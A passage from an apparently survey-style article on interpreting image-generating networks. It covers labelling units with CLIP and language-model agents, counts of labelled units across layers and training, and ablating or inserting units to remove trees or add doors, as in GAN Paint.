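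Oikarinen and Weng worked with networks that take images as input. An image generator has to supply its own probe images, so CLIP's scores must be recomputed for each generator. A diffusion model also requires choosing a denoising step.

In a kitchen generator, "kitchen" fits every picture, but the second term in CLIP-Dissect's score removes most of the word's advantage because it is equally probable for all units. Stoves and cupboards are harder to separate because they appear together in most of the pictures. Without positions, CLIP-Dissect has little basis for telling a stove unit from a cupboard unit. It can also name things that appear in none of the probe images. Oikarinen and Weng obtained the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units in a classifier using a collection without any dogs, presumably from images that partly resembled the breed. This is useful for a classifier, but labelling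 a generator unit with something the generator never draws would be misleading.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On-the-fly Object Detection using StyleGAN with CLIP Guidance*, solved the problem of position for StyleGAN, another GAN, which they had trained on satellite images. They took the generated pictures that activated each unit most, blanked out the regions where the unit was inactive, and gave CLIP only what remained. In each layer with maps of at least 16×16, they picked the unit whose masked pictures best matched the prompt "an aerial photograph of airplanes". The regions where these units were active did fall on aircraft. The search starts from a concept and always returns the best-matching unit, even when the match is poor. Labelling every unit in this way would need a list of prompts and a cutoff for rejecting poor matches.

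They treated the units' active regions as annotations and trained a separate aircraft detector on generated pictures. On real satellite photographs, the best version reached an F1 score (which combines missed aircraft and false alarms, with 1 as the best value) of 0.42, compared with 0.78 to 0.82 for detectors trained on human annotations of real photographs. The gap also reflects the difference between generated and real pictures, so it doesn't measure only how well the units locate aircraft.

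### Descriptions by language models and agents

General-purpose language models can describe units, so a specially trained captioner is not necessary. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe units of GPT-2. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the unit's activation at each word and writes a short explanation, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise in *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 then predicts the unit's activations on other text from the explanation alone, and the accuracy of these predictions is the explanation's score. GPT-2 takes text as input as well as producing it, so the problem of finding shared probes for generators does not arise.

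OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 units and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports high error rates even for the highest-scoring explanations.

Vision researchers adapted the idea to images. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) uses existing models in sequence to caption images, condense the captions (GPT-3.5 Turbo), and generate further images (the diffusion model Stable Diffusion). *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) captions each image patch and gives a language model the captions along with the activations, as Bills and colleagues did with text.

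All these methods start from images that the researchers already have. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a system that can also run experiments. In MAIA, GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, writes Python code to operate a set of tools. MAIA often begins with the 15 photographs that activate a unit most and forms a hypothesis. It then generates test images with Stable Diffusion, or edits existing images, and measures the unit again. If a unit seems to respond to bow ties, for instance, MAIA can compare its response to a bow tie on a pet with its response to one on a child.

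Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks: ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP's image encoder. They generated new images from MAIA's descriptions and checked whether these activated the units. The descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often as well as those of human experts. MAIA still needed human guidance because it tended to seek confirmation of its first idea and to draw conclusions from too few images.

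Later agents differ mainly in how they organise the experiments. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends MAIA's tools and gives the agent more freedom in the code it writes. *SAGE* (2025), which studies language models, splits the work among four roles, one of which decides after each test whether to accept, reject or refine an explanation. The version of MAIA in *AnyBottle* (2026) runs for up to 25 rounds per concept. At 25 rounds each, labelling the 8,736 BigGAN units in MILAN's collection could take 218,400 rounds, whereas CLIP-Dissect labels whole layers in minutes.

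Much of this recent work has moved from labelling units to labelling the features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Each of these directions is a feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies the same agent to units and learned features. Its descriptions reached over 75% mean accuracy on units in a language model trained to have few connections.

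Other projects describe what a feature does to the output, which matters more for a generator. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) changes a feature inside a language model and records which meanings become more or less likely in the text, as well as which inputs activate the feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) changes features inside a model that accepts images and has that model describe the result.

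MAIA describes networks that take images as input, and it uses Stable Diffusion only to make test images. Its experiments would therefore not work on an ordinary GAN. A text-to-image generator is more suitable, since an agent could vary the prompt and measure the unit's activation as the image forms.

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) applied the simpler procedure, without experiments, to such a generator, FLUX.1 Schnell. This transformer can produce a picture in a single denoising step, so they did not have to choose which step to study. They marked each unit's activations in blue on the pictures that activated it most, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described the common pattern. Gemini then rated how well the description fitted the blue regions in individual pictures. Units generally scored lower than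 learned features from the same layer, but several scored very high. These units were active on connected areas with a fixed meaning, and Shabalin and colleagues think the units probably help to produce what appears there.

Their scores give little indication of what kind of concept a description names. When they compared two methods of finding features, one mostly found colours, textures and regions of the picture, and the other found more concrete things such as hats and faces, but both received similar scores. They also warn that the procedure may pick up simple characteristics of an image, such as its colour.

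## What labels show about layers, architectures and training data

Dissecting a layer produces a list of several hundred units, some labeled with a concept and an IoU score and the rest unlabeled. To compare layers or generators, researchers summarize these lists as counts, but two reasonable counts can rank the same layers in opposite orders.

### Four counts

Take a layer with N units. Let $m_u$ be the highest IoU that unit u reaches with any concept, $c_u$ the concept that gives this score, and τ the cutoff below which a label does not count. Four numbers then describe the layer:

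- the number of labelled units, $L = |\{u : m_u > \tau\}|$
- the number of distinct concepts, $D = |\{c_u : m_u > \tau\}|$
- the share of the layer that has a label, $L/N$
- the mean IoU of the labelled units, $\bar{m} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{u:\,m_u > \tau} m_u$

Bau and colleagues found 65 sofa units among the 512 in layer 4 of the living-room generator. These units add 65 to L and 12.7 percentage points to the share, which both measure how much of the layer matches the vocabulary. They add only 1 to D, which measures how much of the vocabulary the layer covers. L and the share would be the same if the 65 units had matched 65 different concepts.

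The table shows three invented layers.

| Layer | Units | Labelled units | Share | Distinct concepts | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 | 80 | 16% | 12 | 0.14 |
| B | 512 | 60 | 12% | 30 | 0.10 |
| C | 32 | 16 | 50% | 8 | 0.18 |

A has the most labelled units, B has the most concepts, and C has the highest mean IoU and the highest share of labelled units. Which of them is the most interpretable therefore depends on the measure.

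Mean IoU can fall while a layer improves. Suppose a layer has 20 labelled units with a mean IoU of 0.20, and further training lifts another 20 units from just below the cutoff to 0.06. The mean over all 40 labelled units is then 0.13, although no unit has got worse.

D depends on how fine-grained the concept list is. The list also counts four artificial halves of every object (top, bottom, left and right) as concepts, so the table units in a dining-room generator can raise D by up to five, one for the whole table and one for each half.

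Layer width also matters. The Progressive GANs that Bau and colleagues dissected have 512 units in each of the first six layers, and the number then halves every two layers, to 256, 128, 64 and finally 32. Layer 4 has 65 sofa units, one more than the total number of units in layer 12. A narrow layer is also less likely to include a rare concept. In a random draw of 32 units from layer 4, about four would be sofa units, but a concept with only one unit would have a 1-in-16 chance of appearing. Dividing L by N corrects for width, but there is no such simple correction for D. Drawing random subsets of equal size from both layers would make a fairer comparison.

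All four numbers also depend on the assumption that one label describes a unit adequately. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some units in layer 6 of a church generator have no single clear concept. Its method averages the activation maps from the pictures that activate a unit most, then generates a representative picture from the average. This picture seems to be blurred for units with mixed concepts. Such a unit is either counted under whichever concept scores highest or not counted at all.

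### Objects in the middle of the generator

Bau and colleagues dissected all 14 internal layers of the living-room generator in 2018.

| Layers | Grid | Units per layer | What the units match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4×4 | 512 | Almost no objects |
| 4 to 7 | 8×8 to 32×32 | 512, then 256 in layer 7 | Many objects and parts, with the most varied object labels in layers 4 to 6 |
| 10 to 14 | 64×64 to 256×256 | 128 to 32 | Mainly materials and other local patterns |

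Width cannot explain the rise from layer 1 to layer 4, because both have 512 units. It probably explains part of the later decline, since layer 14 has only 32 units and so could not have more than 32 labels. But it doesn't explain why the kinds of label also change, because a layer of 32 units could still have a sofa unit, a table unit and a lamp unit.

The coarse grid partly explains layer 1's lack of labeled units. Each cell covers 64×64 pixels, a sixteenth of the picture, so no unit can follow the outline of a lamp. But a sofa can fill several cells, and a unit devoted to sofas should be able to reach the 2018 cutoff, an IoU of only 0.05, even on a 4×4 grid. Bau and colleagues call the layer "entangled", meaning that it contains information about sofas, as every layer must, but individual units do not correlate well with that information.

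In the last layers, the grid is as fine as the picture and a unit could trace a sofa exactly, so a coarse grid can't explain the lack of object labels there. The most likely cause is that these layers render surfaces, so a unit that helps render a woven texture is active wherever that texture occurs, whether on a sofa, a basket or a rug.

The concepts that the late units match are less certain. Bau and colleagues (2018) described them as materials, edges and colours, but *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) summarises the same work as finding materials and shapes. The 2018 concept list contains 25 materials but no edges, colours or shapes, so these descriptions presumably come partly from looking at the pictures that activate the units, not only from counting labels.

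### A kitchen generator beside a scene classifier

In 2020, Bau and colleagues used the same list of concepts to label units in a generator of kitchen images and in VGG-16, a classifier trained to sort photographs into 365 types of scene. In the classifier, the variety of object labels increases towards the end and peaks at the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, while the variety of part labels peaks two layers earlier, at conv5_1. In the generator, both peak in the middle, at layer 5.

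| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen generator, layer 5 (units) | 19 | 41 | 1 | 6 |
| VGG-16, conv5_1 (classes) | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| VGG-16, conv5_3 (classes) | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

As the paper words it, the generator's figures count units and the classifier's count classes, so the figures are L in one row and D in the others. The classifier still covers more kinds of object, because the generator's 19 object units cannot match more than 19 classes. We cannot tell from these figures which network covers more kinds of part. The generator's 41 part units could match as many as 41 different parts or fewer than the classifier's 22, and Bau and colleagues mention that concepts such as "oven" and "chair" have many units each.

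Training data could account for much of the difference in object classes. The classifier was trained on scenes that included airfields, ski resorts and bedrooms, while the generator was trained only on kitchens, which probably don't contain as many as 51 object classes.

Bau and colleagues also note that the generator matches more parts than whole objects, unlike the classifier. This may be partly because every mask must cover 1% of the pixels. Suppose cabinets cover 20% of all pixels in generated kitchens and a unit is active only on cabinets. Its IoU with "cabinet" is then 1/20, or 0.05. The upper halves of the cabinets cover 10%. If 60% of the unit's mask falls on them, its IoU with "top of cabinet" is 0.6/10.4, or 0.058, and the unit counts as a part unit. Even 53% would be enough. Across 365 types of scene, cabinets cover a much smaller share of all pixels. When an object covers less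 than the mask does, the whole-object label has the advantage, because the mask is too large for half of the object. So the fixed mask size favours part labels more in a kitchen generator than in a general classifier.

The position of the peak is a more reliable finding. The peak falls at layers 4 to 6 in the living-room generator and at layer 5 in the kitchen generator, even though the training photographs and threshold rules differ.

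A generator is at most a rough reversal of a classifier, since an exact one would put the objects in the generator's first layer, which is nearly empty. The generator's early layers may correspond to the three layers after conv5_3 in VGG-16, which the method cannot label because their units have no activation maps. The grids support this reading, since conv5_3 has 14×14 cells and layer 5 of the generator has 16×16. Perhaps objects are simply easiest to label at about that resolution. But resolution is not the whole explanation, because the number of object classes rises from 28 in conv5_1 to 51 in conv5_3, although both layers have the same grid and 512 units.

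### Counts during training

Bau and colleagues also dissected layer 4 of a bedroom generator at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. The number of units that match objects (L), the number of object classes (D) and the mean IoU all rose as training went on. This agreement is informative because the three measures can move in different directions.

Layer 4 keeps the same width throughout training, which removes one of the problems of comparing layers. But Progressive GAN training starts at low resolution, so the segmentation model is applied to blurry pictures at first and sharp ones later. Some of the rise in labels could come from better segmentation, even if the units stayed the same. Comparing only checkpoints after the last increase in resolution would reduce this effect. Early in training, the generator also produces few recognisable beds for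 a unit to match.

### Layout before objects in StyleGAN

Unit labels cannot show where a generator determines a room's layout, because no segmentation class represents camera angle. In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) instead looked for layout by changing the inputs to particular layers.

They mainly studied StyleGAN, whose design makes this possible. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) explain in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* that a small network first turns the random numbers z into a second vector, w. Each layer of the generator then applies its own learned transformation to w, which yields two numbers per unit. The generator rescales the unit's activation map to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, multiplies it by one of these numbers and adds the other. Changing w for a single layer therefore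 turns that layer's units up or down without changing the w that other layers receive.

Yang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They generated 500,000 pictures and had existing classifiers score each one for properties such as "indoor lighting" or "bedroom". For layout, they used a model that finds the line where two walls meet and recorded how far it lies to the left or right of the centre. For colour, they used the distribution of hues.
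2. For each property, they took the 2,000 pictures with the highest scores and the 2,000 with the lowest, and fitted a flat boundary between the codes that had produced them. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, $n_i$, should strengthen property i.
3. They moved 1,000 codes along this direction, generated the pictures again and measured how much the score had risen.

Written out for codes $z^k$, the measure is

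$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\!\left(F_i\big(G(z^k + \lambda n_i)\big) - F_i\big(G(z^k)\big),\; 0\right),$$

where $F_i$ is the classifier's score for property i, K is 1,000 and the step λ is 2. To find the layers responsible for a property, they applied the same step to the transformed code of one layer at a time.

The third step was necessary. In a bedroom generator, a boundary for "railroad" separated the two groups of codes with 72.3% accuracy, although bedrooms have no railroads. The classifier gave every picture some railroad score, and the boundary captured whatever made the scores differ. Being able to read a property from a generator's codes is therefore poor evidence that the generator varies that property.

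In a generator trained on bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms together, the 14 layers fell into four groups. The first two layers control layout, layers 3 to 6 control the objects that distinguish one type of room from another, layers 7 to 12 control attributes such as lighting and material, and the last two control colour. Yang and colleagues asked 20 people which group was best for changing each property. 95% chose the first two layers for layout, 90% chose layers 3 to 6 for objects, and 85% chose layers 7 to 12 for attributes. Agreement was lowest for colour, with 75% choosing the last two layers and 25% choosing layers 7 to 12.

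Like Progressive GAN, StyleGAN doubles its grid every two layers, so its layers 3 to 6 work at 8×8 and 16×16, the grids at which Bau and colleagues found the most varied object labels. Measuring the overlap between units and objects therefore places objects at the same grid sizes as changing the generator and watching the output. The StyleGAN result also suggests why the first layer of the living-room generator has no labeled units. Its units may follow the layout of the room, which the concept list doesn't include. This is a guess, because it applies a StyleGAN result to Progressive GAN, which receives z only in its first layer and so doesn't allow the same test.

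Yang and colleagues found that directions for layout, objects, lighting and colour all changed only the layout when applied to the first two layers. The layer therefore seems to limit what a change can affect, whichever direction is used. The measure has a weakness, though, because it counts increases but sets decreases to zero, so a change that alters pictures at random also gets a positive score. If half of the pictures gained 0.1 and half lost 0.1, Δs would be 0.05 even though the average change was zero. The user study is a useful check on this, because people would presumably not choose a layer that only scrambles the room.

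BigGAN also feeds its random input to every layer. Yang and colleagues split its 12 layers into two halves and found that attributes changed best in the upper half, as in StyleGAN. They did not look for objects by layer in BigGAN, because it receives the scene's class as a separate input.

### Two changes to the architecture

In 2018, Bau and colleagues compared layer 4 in three versions of the Progressive GAN by Karras and colleagues: a baseline, the baseline with minibatch statistics, and a version with both minibatch statistics and pixelwise normalisation.

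A discriminator normally judges each picture separately, so a generator can succeed by making the same few convincing pictures repeatedly. Minibatch statistics give the discriminator an extra number that measures how much the pictures in a batch differ, so it can detect a lack of variety. With this addition, the number of object, part and material types that matched units rose by more than 40%.

Pixelwise normalisation gives the generator's activations at every position the same overall size. Adding it raised the number of concept-matching units by 19%.

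The two percentages do not show which change helped more, because 40% is a rise in D and 19% is a rise in L. Each rise fits what its change does. A discriminator that penalizes repetition should push the generator to draw more kinds of things, and a unit can match a concept only if that concept appears in the pictures. Counting the classes that the segmentation model finds in each version's output would show how much of the 40% comes from more varied pictures.

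Normalisation could raise L partly by affecting the measurement. Without it, all units may be more active at some positions than at others, and a fixed threshold then picks up these differences as well as the concept. Normalisation makes a unit's activation depend on its share of the activity at each position, which may suit a fixed threshold better. If so, the extra labels would reflect cleaner masks at least as much as a better-organised generator.

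Image quality improved as the number of labelled units rose. Bau and colleagues measured quality by the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the statistics of small patches in generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. The version with the lowest distance had the most labelled units. But three versions, each adding one component to the last, are weak evidence of a general link between quality and labels. Labels and quality also rose together across the bedroom checkpoints, which adds some support, subject to the reservation about blurry pictures.

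Bau and colleagues warn that the method is not designed to rank generators by quality and does not replace measures such as the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image classifier's features for generated and real pictures. Their warning is sound because a generator could draw excellent sofas without having a sofa unit, if the information were spread thinly over all its units. A poor generator's units can also get false labels when the segmentation model mislabels distorted pictures.

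### Different training photographs

The LSUN generators allow a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture but were trained on different photographs. Bau and colleagues dissected layer 4, which has 512 units, in Progressive GANs for four types of scene. The labels fit the scenes, with seats in the conference-room generator and stoves and cabinets in the kitchen generator. Bau and colleagues describe the set of matched classes as "a map of what a GAN has learned about the data".

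Some of the agreement between labels and training data is automatic. A unit can match stoves only if the generator draws stoves, and a generator trained on kitchens should draw them. The list of labels therefore largely repeats what anyone could learn by looking at the generated pictures, and is informative where it differs from them. If lamps are common in the pictures of two generators but match units in only one, the generators probably arrange information about lamps differently. Two generators can also draw a concept equally often but have different numbers of units that match it. Units that share a label don't necessarily play similar roles, either. By switching off units, Bau and colleagues could remove windows fairly cleanly from conference rooms but not from bedrooms.

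Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison for StyleGAN, using their directions instead of units. They ranked 102 scene attributes by Δs in generators trained on different scenes and looked at the ten highest for each.

| Generator trained on | FID | An attribute among the ten highest |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 6.42 | boating |
| Churches | 4.82 | touring |
| Towers | 5.99 | touring |
| Living rooms | 5.16 | reading |
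| Kitchens | 5.06 | eating |
| Restaurants | 4.03 | socialising |

"Sunny" scored high for all the outdoor generators and "lighting" for all the indoor ones. These attributes come closer than a list of objects to showing what a generator varies, because an attribute could score high only if it changed when Yang and colleagues changed the code. For example, "enclosed area" applies to nearly every bedroom, but their measure excluded it for the bedroom generator because no change to the code could open up the room.

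The attribute names can be misleading. When "eating" increases in a StyleGAN kitchen, the generator probably adds or enlarges something that the attribute classifier associates with eating, such as a table, rather than adding people at dinner. Yang and colleagues mention that some of the classifiers are inaccurate and lead to poor directions. The generators also differ in more than their subject. The indoor training sets range from 626,000 restaurants to 1.3 million living rooms, and the FID scores show that some generators imitate their photographs better than others.

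Yang and colleagues' generator for three types of room shows how the contents of different datasets can share one network. They took 500 generated living rooms, moved their codes towards "bedroom" and then towards "dining room", and used a segmentation model to track what each pixel became. Ceilings and floors mostly stayed the same. Sofas turned into beds and pillows, and beds turned into tables and chairs. A lamp at the edge of one living room stayed in place when the room became a bedroom. Sofa and bed seem to fill the same slot in this generator, and the code determines which appears. Some units labelled "sofa" in a living-room generator might therefore do much the same job as units labelled "bed" in a separate bedroom generator, even though the labels would suggest a plain difference in content.

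Concept labels are harder to apply outside everyday scenes because the segmentation model may lack the right vocabulary. A model trained on rooms and streets has no classes for tissue or lesions, so the standard counts would be near zero for a medical generator regardless of what its units do. *Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images* (2020) trains a StyleGAN on medical images and uses it to show how an image would have to change for a separate diagnostic model to give a different answer. Because it studies the diagnostic model, it doesn't need to label the generator's units. Labels are easier to apply to aerial photographs, where Lu and colleagues used CLIP to find aircraft units. *Network Bending* also mentions an adaptation of dissection to music generation.

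### Comparing classifiers by meaning

Recent work on classifiers replaces the fixed list of segmentation classes with CLIP. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most developed version, SemanticLens. For each unit, it takes the images that activate the unit most (30 are enough for ImageNet) and crops them to the region that matters for the unit. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors, ϑ, represents the unit. The vectors for all units share one space, even across layers and architectures.

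A unit's label is the word or phrase whose CLIP vector lies closest to ϑ, if it is closer than the vector for an empty text. Users choose the candidate labels, which can be broad ("animals", "objects") or narrow ("elephant"). They can then compare two networks by counting the units in each category. In ResNet50v2, a classifier trained on ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred units related to dogs. ImageNet's thousand classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, so the count probably reflects the training labels as much as the architecture. They also searched for concepts with no matching unit, found that Angus and Hereford were missing among the ox breeds they tried, and suggest that more training images of these breeds might help.

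The vectors also allow a comparison without any labels. For networks M and N with sets of unit vectors $V_M$ and $V_N$,

$$S_{M \to N} = \frac{1}{|V_M|}\sum_{\vartheta \in V_M}\;\max_{\vartheta' \in V_N}\cos(\vartheta, \vartheta').$$

The score $S_{M \to N}$ matches each unit in network M with the most similar unit in network N and averages the similarities. The score can change when the networks are swapped. Suppose M has ten dog units, and N has ten dog units and ten bird units. If the similarity is 0.9 between dog units and 0.5 between a dog unit and a bird unit, then $S_{M \to N}$ is 0.9 but $S_{N \to M}$ is 0.7, because the bird units have no close match in M. The difference between the two scores shows which network covers more concepts, which a single similarity score would not show.

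Dreyer and colleagues compared ResNet50v2 with an older ResNet50 that had the same design but less extensive training and lower accuracy. Both networks have units for birds, but ResNet50v2 has more specific units, such as those for particular textures of dog fur, while the older network has more abstract units that serve several classes. For example, the older network uses a unit that responds to mop-like things to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. ResNet50v2 has a separate unit for the Komondor. ResNet50v2 would score higher here on a count of distinct concepts, although sharing a unit between two classes is arguably more efficient.

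Three further measures provide some of the same information as the four counts. Clarity is the average similarity between the images that activate a unit, and like IoU it is high when the unit has one consistent theme. Redundancy is the average similarity between each unit in a set and its nearest neighbour in that set. Sixty-five sofa units would raise it, so it captures the difference between L and D without a list of concepts. Polysemanticity is the degree to which a unit responds to unrelated things, measured by splitting the unit's images into two clusters and taking the distance between their average vectors. This would detect some of the mixed units that a single label conceals.

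Dreyer and colleagues caution that units with similar meanings may serve different functions. Zebra stripes and the stripes of a fish are close in CLIP's embedding space, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may need a separate unit for each. They also found that VGG-16 has several polysemantic units, while wider and more accurate networks tend to have more specialised ones. The wider networks were also more accurate, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of width and accuracy.

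Replacing the model that interprets the images changes the vocabulary available to SemanticLens. For a classifier that detects melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues could use a version of CLIP for skin lesions and check the units against the signs that dermatologists look for. A medical generator could in principle be examined in the same way. But comparing two generators would be harder than comparing two classifiers. The two ResNets were given the same photographs, so differences between their vectors come from the networks. Generators produce their own images, so if one draws stoves in bright modern kitchens and the other in dim old ones, the vectors for their stove units will differ even if the units do the same thing.

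## Switching labelled units on and off to test causes and edit images

A unit's map can match the trees in an image almost perfectly even if the unit contributes little to drawing them. For example, if the next layer's weights on the unit are close to zero, removing the unit would change almost nothing. To test whether a unit affects the image, researchers overwrite its values partway through the computation and run the remaining layers to see what changes.

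### Forcing units off and on

Bau and colleagues replace the activations of the chosen units U at the chosen positions P with fixed values and leave the rest of the layer as it was:

$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\overline{U,P}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\overline{U,P}}).$$

The first operation, ablation, sets the chosen units to zero. The second, insertion, sets each of them to a constant k that depends on the class. For doors, k is the unit's average activation at positions where generated pictures contain doors, weighted by how much of each position the door covers.

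The average causal effect of the units on class c is the difference between the two results,

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\left[s_c(x_i)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\left[s_c(x_a)\right],$$

where $s_c$ records whether the segmentation model finds the class at the tested positions. Bau and colleagues divide this by the class's usual frequency so that they can compare rare classes with common ones. To take invented figures, suppose trees cover 15% of the tested area in untouched pictures, 60% with the units on and 6% with them off. The effect is 0.54, or 3.6 after division by 0.15. Doors might cover 1% normally, 5% with their units on and 0.5% with them off. Their effect is only 0.045, but 4.5 after division.

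The formula combines adding and removing in one number. In the door example, 4 of the 4.5 percentage points come from insertion, so a large effect doesn't guarantee that the units can remove existing doors. For their removal experiments, Bau and colleagues report only the share of the class's pixels that disappear.

Ablating a unit by setting it to zero switches it off only if the unit is normally near zero when its concept is absent. For other units, zero may be an unusual value, and part of the change in the picture could come from later layers reacting to unfamiliar input.

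### Choosing twenty units

Objects usually depend on several units, so the test needs a set of them. A layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ different sets of 20, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead give every unit a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1, which is the degree of intervention. Partial ablation multiplies the unit's activation by $1 - \alpha_u$, and partial insertion replaces it with $\alpha_u k_u + (1 - \alpha_u) r_u$. The effect now changes smoothly with 512 numbers, so gradient descent can improve them together:

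$$\alpha^{*} = \arg\min_{\alpha}\left(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\right).$$

The first term rewards a large effect, and the second penalises intervening on many units. The search has four steps:

1. Start each weight at the unit's IoU with the class, divided by the highest IoU of any unit in the layer. The best-matching unit starts at 1.
2. Sample pictures and positions. Half of the positions contain the class. The other half do not, but would if every unit there were set to k. For doors, this avoids spending most of the search on sky and grass.
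3. Adjust the weights to improve the objective, and bring any that leave the range from 0 to 1 back to its edge.
4. Keep the 20 largest weights and set the rest to zero.

The last step is needed because this kind of penalty shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero. Bau and colleagues chose 20 units so that they could compare classes and generators on equal terms, though trees may depend on more or fewer units than that.

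In a church generator, they removed larger and larger sets of tree units, chosen either by optimising for their effect or by IoU alone. The optimised sets had the greater effect. IoU scores each unit separately and doesn't account for what later layers do with it, so choosing by IoU can select several units with nearly the same map and little influence. The optimisation tests units in combination through all later layers, so it could select a unit that matches only tree trunks if that unit strongly affects the output. Some of the advantage is automatic, though, because the optimisation maximises the same quantity that the comparison measures, using the same segmentation model.

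A classifier experiment gives more independent evidence that units' labels match their effects. In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed units one at a time from the last convolutional layer of the scene classifier VGG-16 and measured how much worse it became at recognising ski resorts. The four units that mattered most were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree, although the labels had played no part in the selection. Removing these four reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%, so the 20 units were nearly sufficient for this class as well as necessary. Testing sufficiency this way is harder in a generator, because removing 492 of 512 units would presumably leave no recognisable scene.

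### Removing trees, people and windows

The clearest figure for a generator comes from the same 2020 paper, in which Bau and colleagues ranked the units in layer 4 of a church generator by their IoU with trees and removed the top 20. Over 10,000 generated images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, while buildings stayed the same and the images looked about as realistic as before. These units therefore help to draw trees, but other units must account for the nearly half of the tree area that remained. Because the 20 units were chosen by overlap, an optimised set might have removed more.

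Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator computes details of the building that the trees then hide, and that it has learned a structured model of the scene rather than a flat pattern of pixels. But the generator may not compute those details until the tree signal is removed. Layer 4 has only 8×8 positions, and the ten layers between it and the output layer might then extend the neighbouring wall into the gap. Either way, the later layers fill the gap with something that suits the building.

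Some objects are much harder to remove than others. In 2018, Bau and colleagues found 20 units for each of five classes in a conference-room generator, switched them off, and measured the removed pixels in 1,000 pictures. Switching off the units removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

They also removed windows from generators trained on five types of scene, again using 20 units chosen separately for each generator. Windows disappeared readily from conference rooms and less readily from the other scenes. In bedrooms, they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. Sometimes the windows became smaller or fewer, and sometimes similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced them. The pixel count therefore somewhat overstates how well removal worked, since a window that turns into a painting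 counts as removed even though a framed rectangle remains on the wall.

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned to include it in almost every scene of that type. Conference rooms nearly always have chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. Their measurements don't test this guess. An equally simple explanation is that the bedroom generator spreads windows over more than 20 units, so switching off 20 leaves more of the signal behind. Switching off larger sets of units would help to separate the two explanations. A stronger test would be to train several bedroom generators, each on a dataset with a different share of images that have windows, and check whether windows become harder to remove as they become more common.

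### Adding doors

Inserting an object shows how much it depends on its surroundings. In the church generator, Bau and colleagues took the 20 units with the highest IoU for doors and set each to its threshold value, which it exceeds at only 1% of positions. They did this at every position in layer 4 for 10,000 pictures and counted the new door pixels. Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and almost never in trees or sky.

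The same 20 values produced different doors in different places. Bau and colleagues report on their project page that the result could be a heavy door facing left on a large stone wall, or a curtained door facing right on a small hut. The units therefore seem to control whether a door appears, while the rest of the layer determines its size, direction and material. If the picture already had a small door at that position, insertion could enlarge it.

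Bau and colleagues traced what happens to a door signal that produces no door by switching on the 20 door units at single positions and measuring how much every later layer changed. They divided the change in each later unit by that unit's usual activity so that naturally strong units would not dominate the average. The change was small at layer 4, grew through the following layers and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, the last layer before the image, it was larger when the door units had been switched on near buildings than near trees or sky. So the later layers respond differently to the same input depending on what surrounds it.

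Bau and colleagues left open how the later layers suppress a door in the sky. One plausible reason is that the other 492 units at that position still have values typical of sky, and the 20 door units cannot outweigh them. Forcing all 512 units to door values would test this. Door activations in the sky also rarely, if ever, occurred in training, so the later layers may just not have learned to turn them into a door. It is therefore unclear whether the generator has learned a rule against doors in the sky.

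### Painting with units

Bau and colleagues turned ablation and insertion into an editing tool called GAN Paint. The user picks a concept such as "door", "brick" or "dome", each linked to 20 units, and draws or erases on a generated picture. Drawing activates those units under the brush, erasing sets them to zero, and the generator then recomputes the picture. The researchers describe GAN Paint as one of the first image editors based on GANs, and the first in which users could paint concepts by changing unit activations directly.

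In one example from Bau and colleagues, the user paints a dome onto a church, and the new picture has a dome in place of the original steeple. The user supplies only the concept and a rough location, and the generator determines how the dome joins the roof. But the user can't choose which dome appears, and a brush stroke in the sky may have no effect, as with the inserted doors. Editing in layer 4 is also coarse, because each position covers 32×32 pixels of the finished picture.

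### Repairing artifacts

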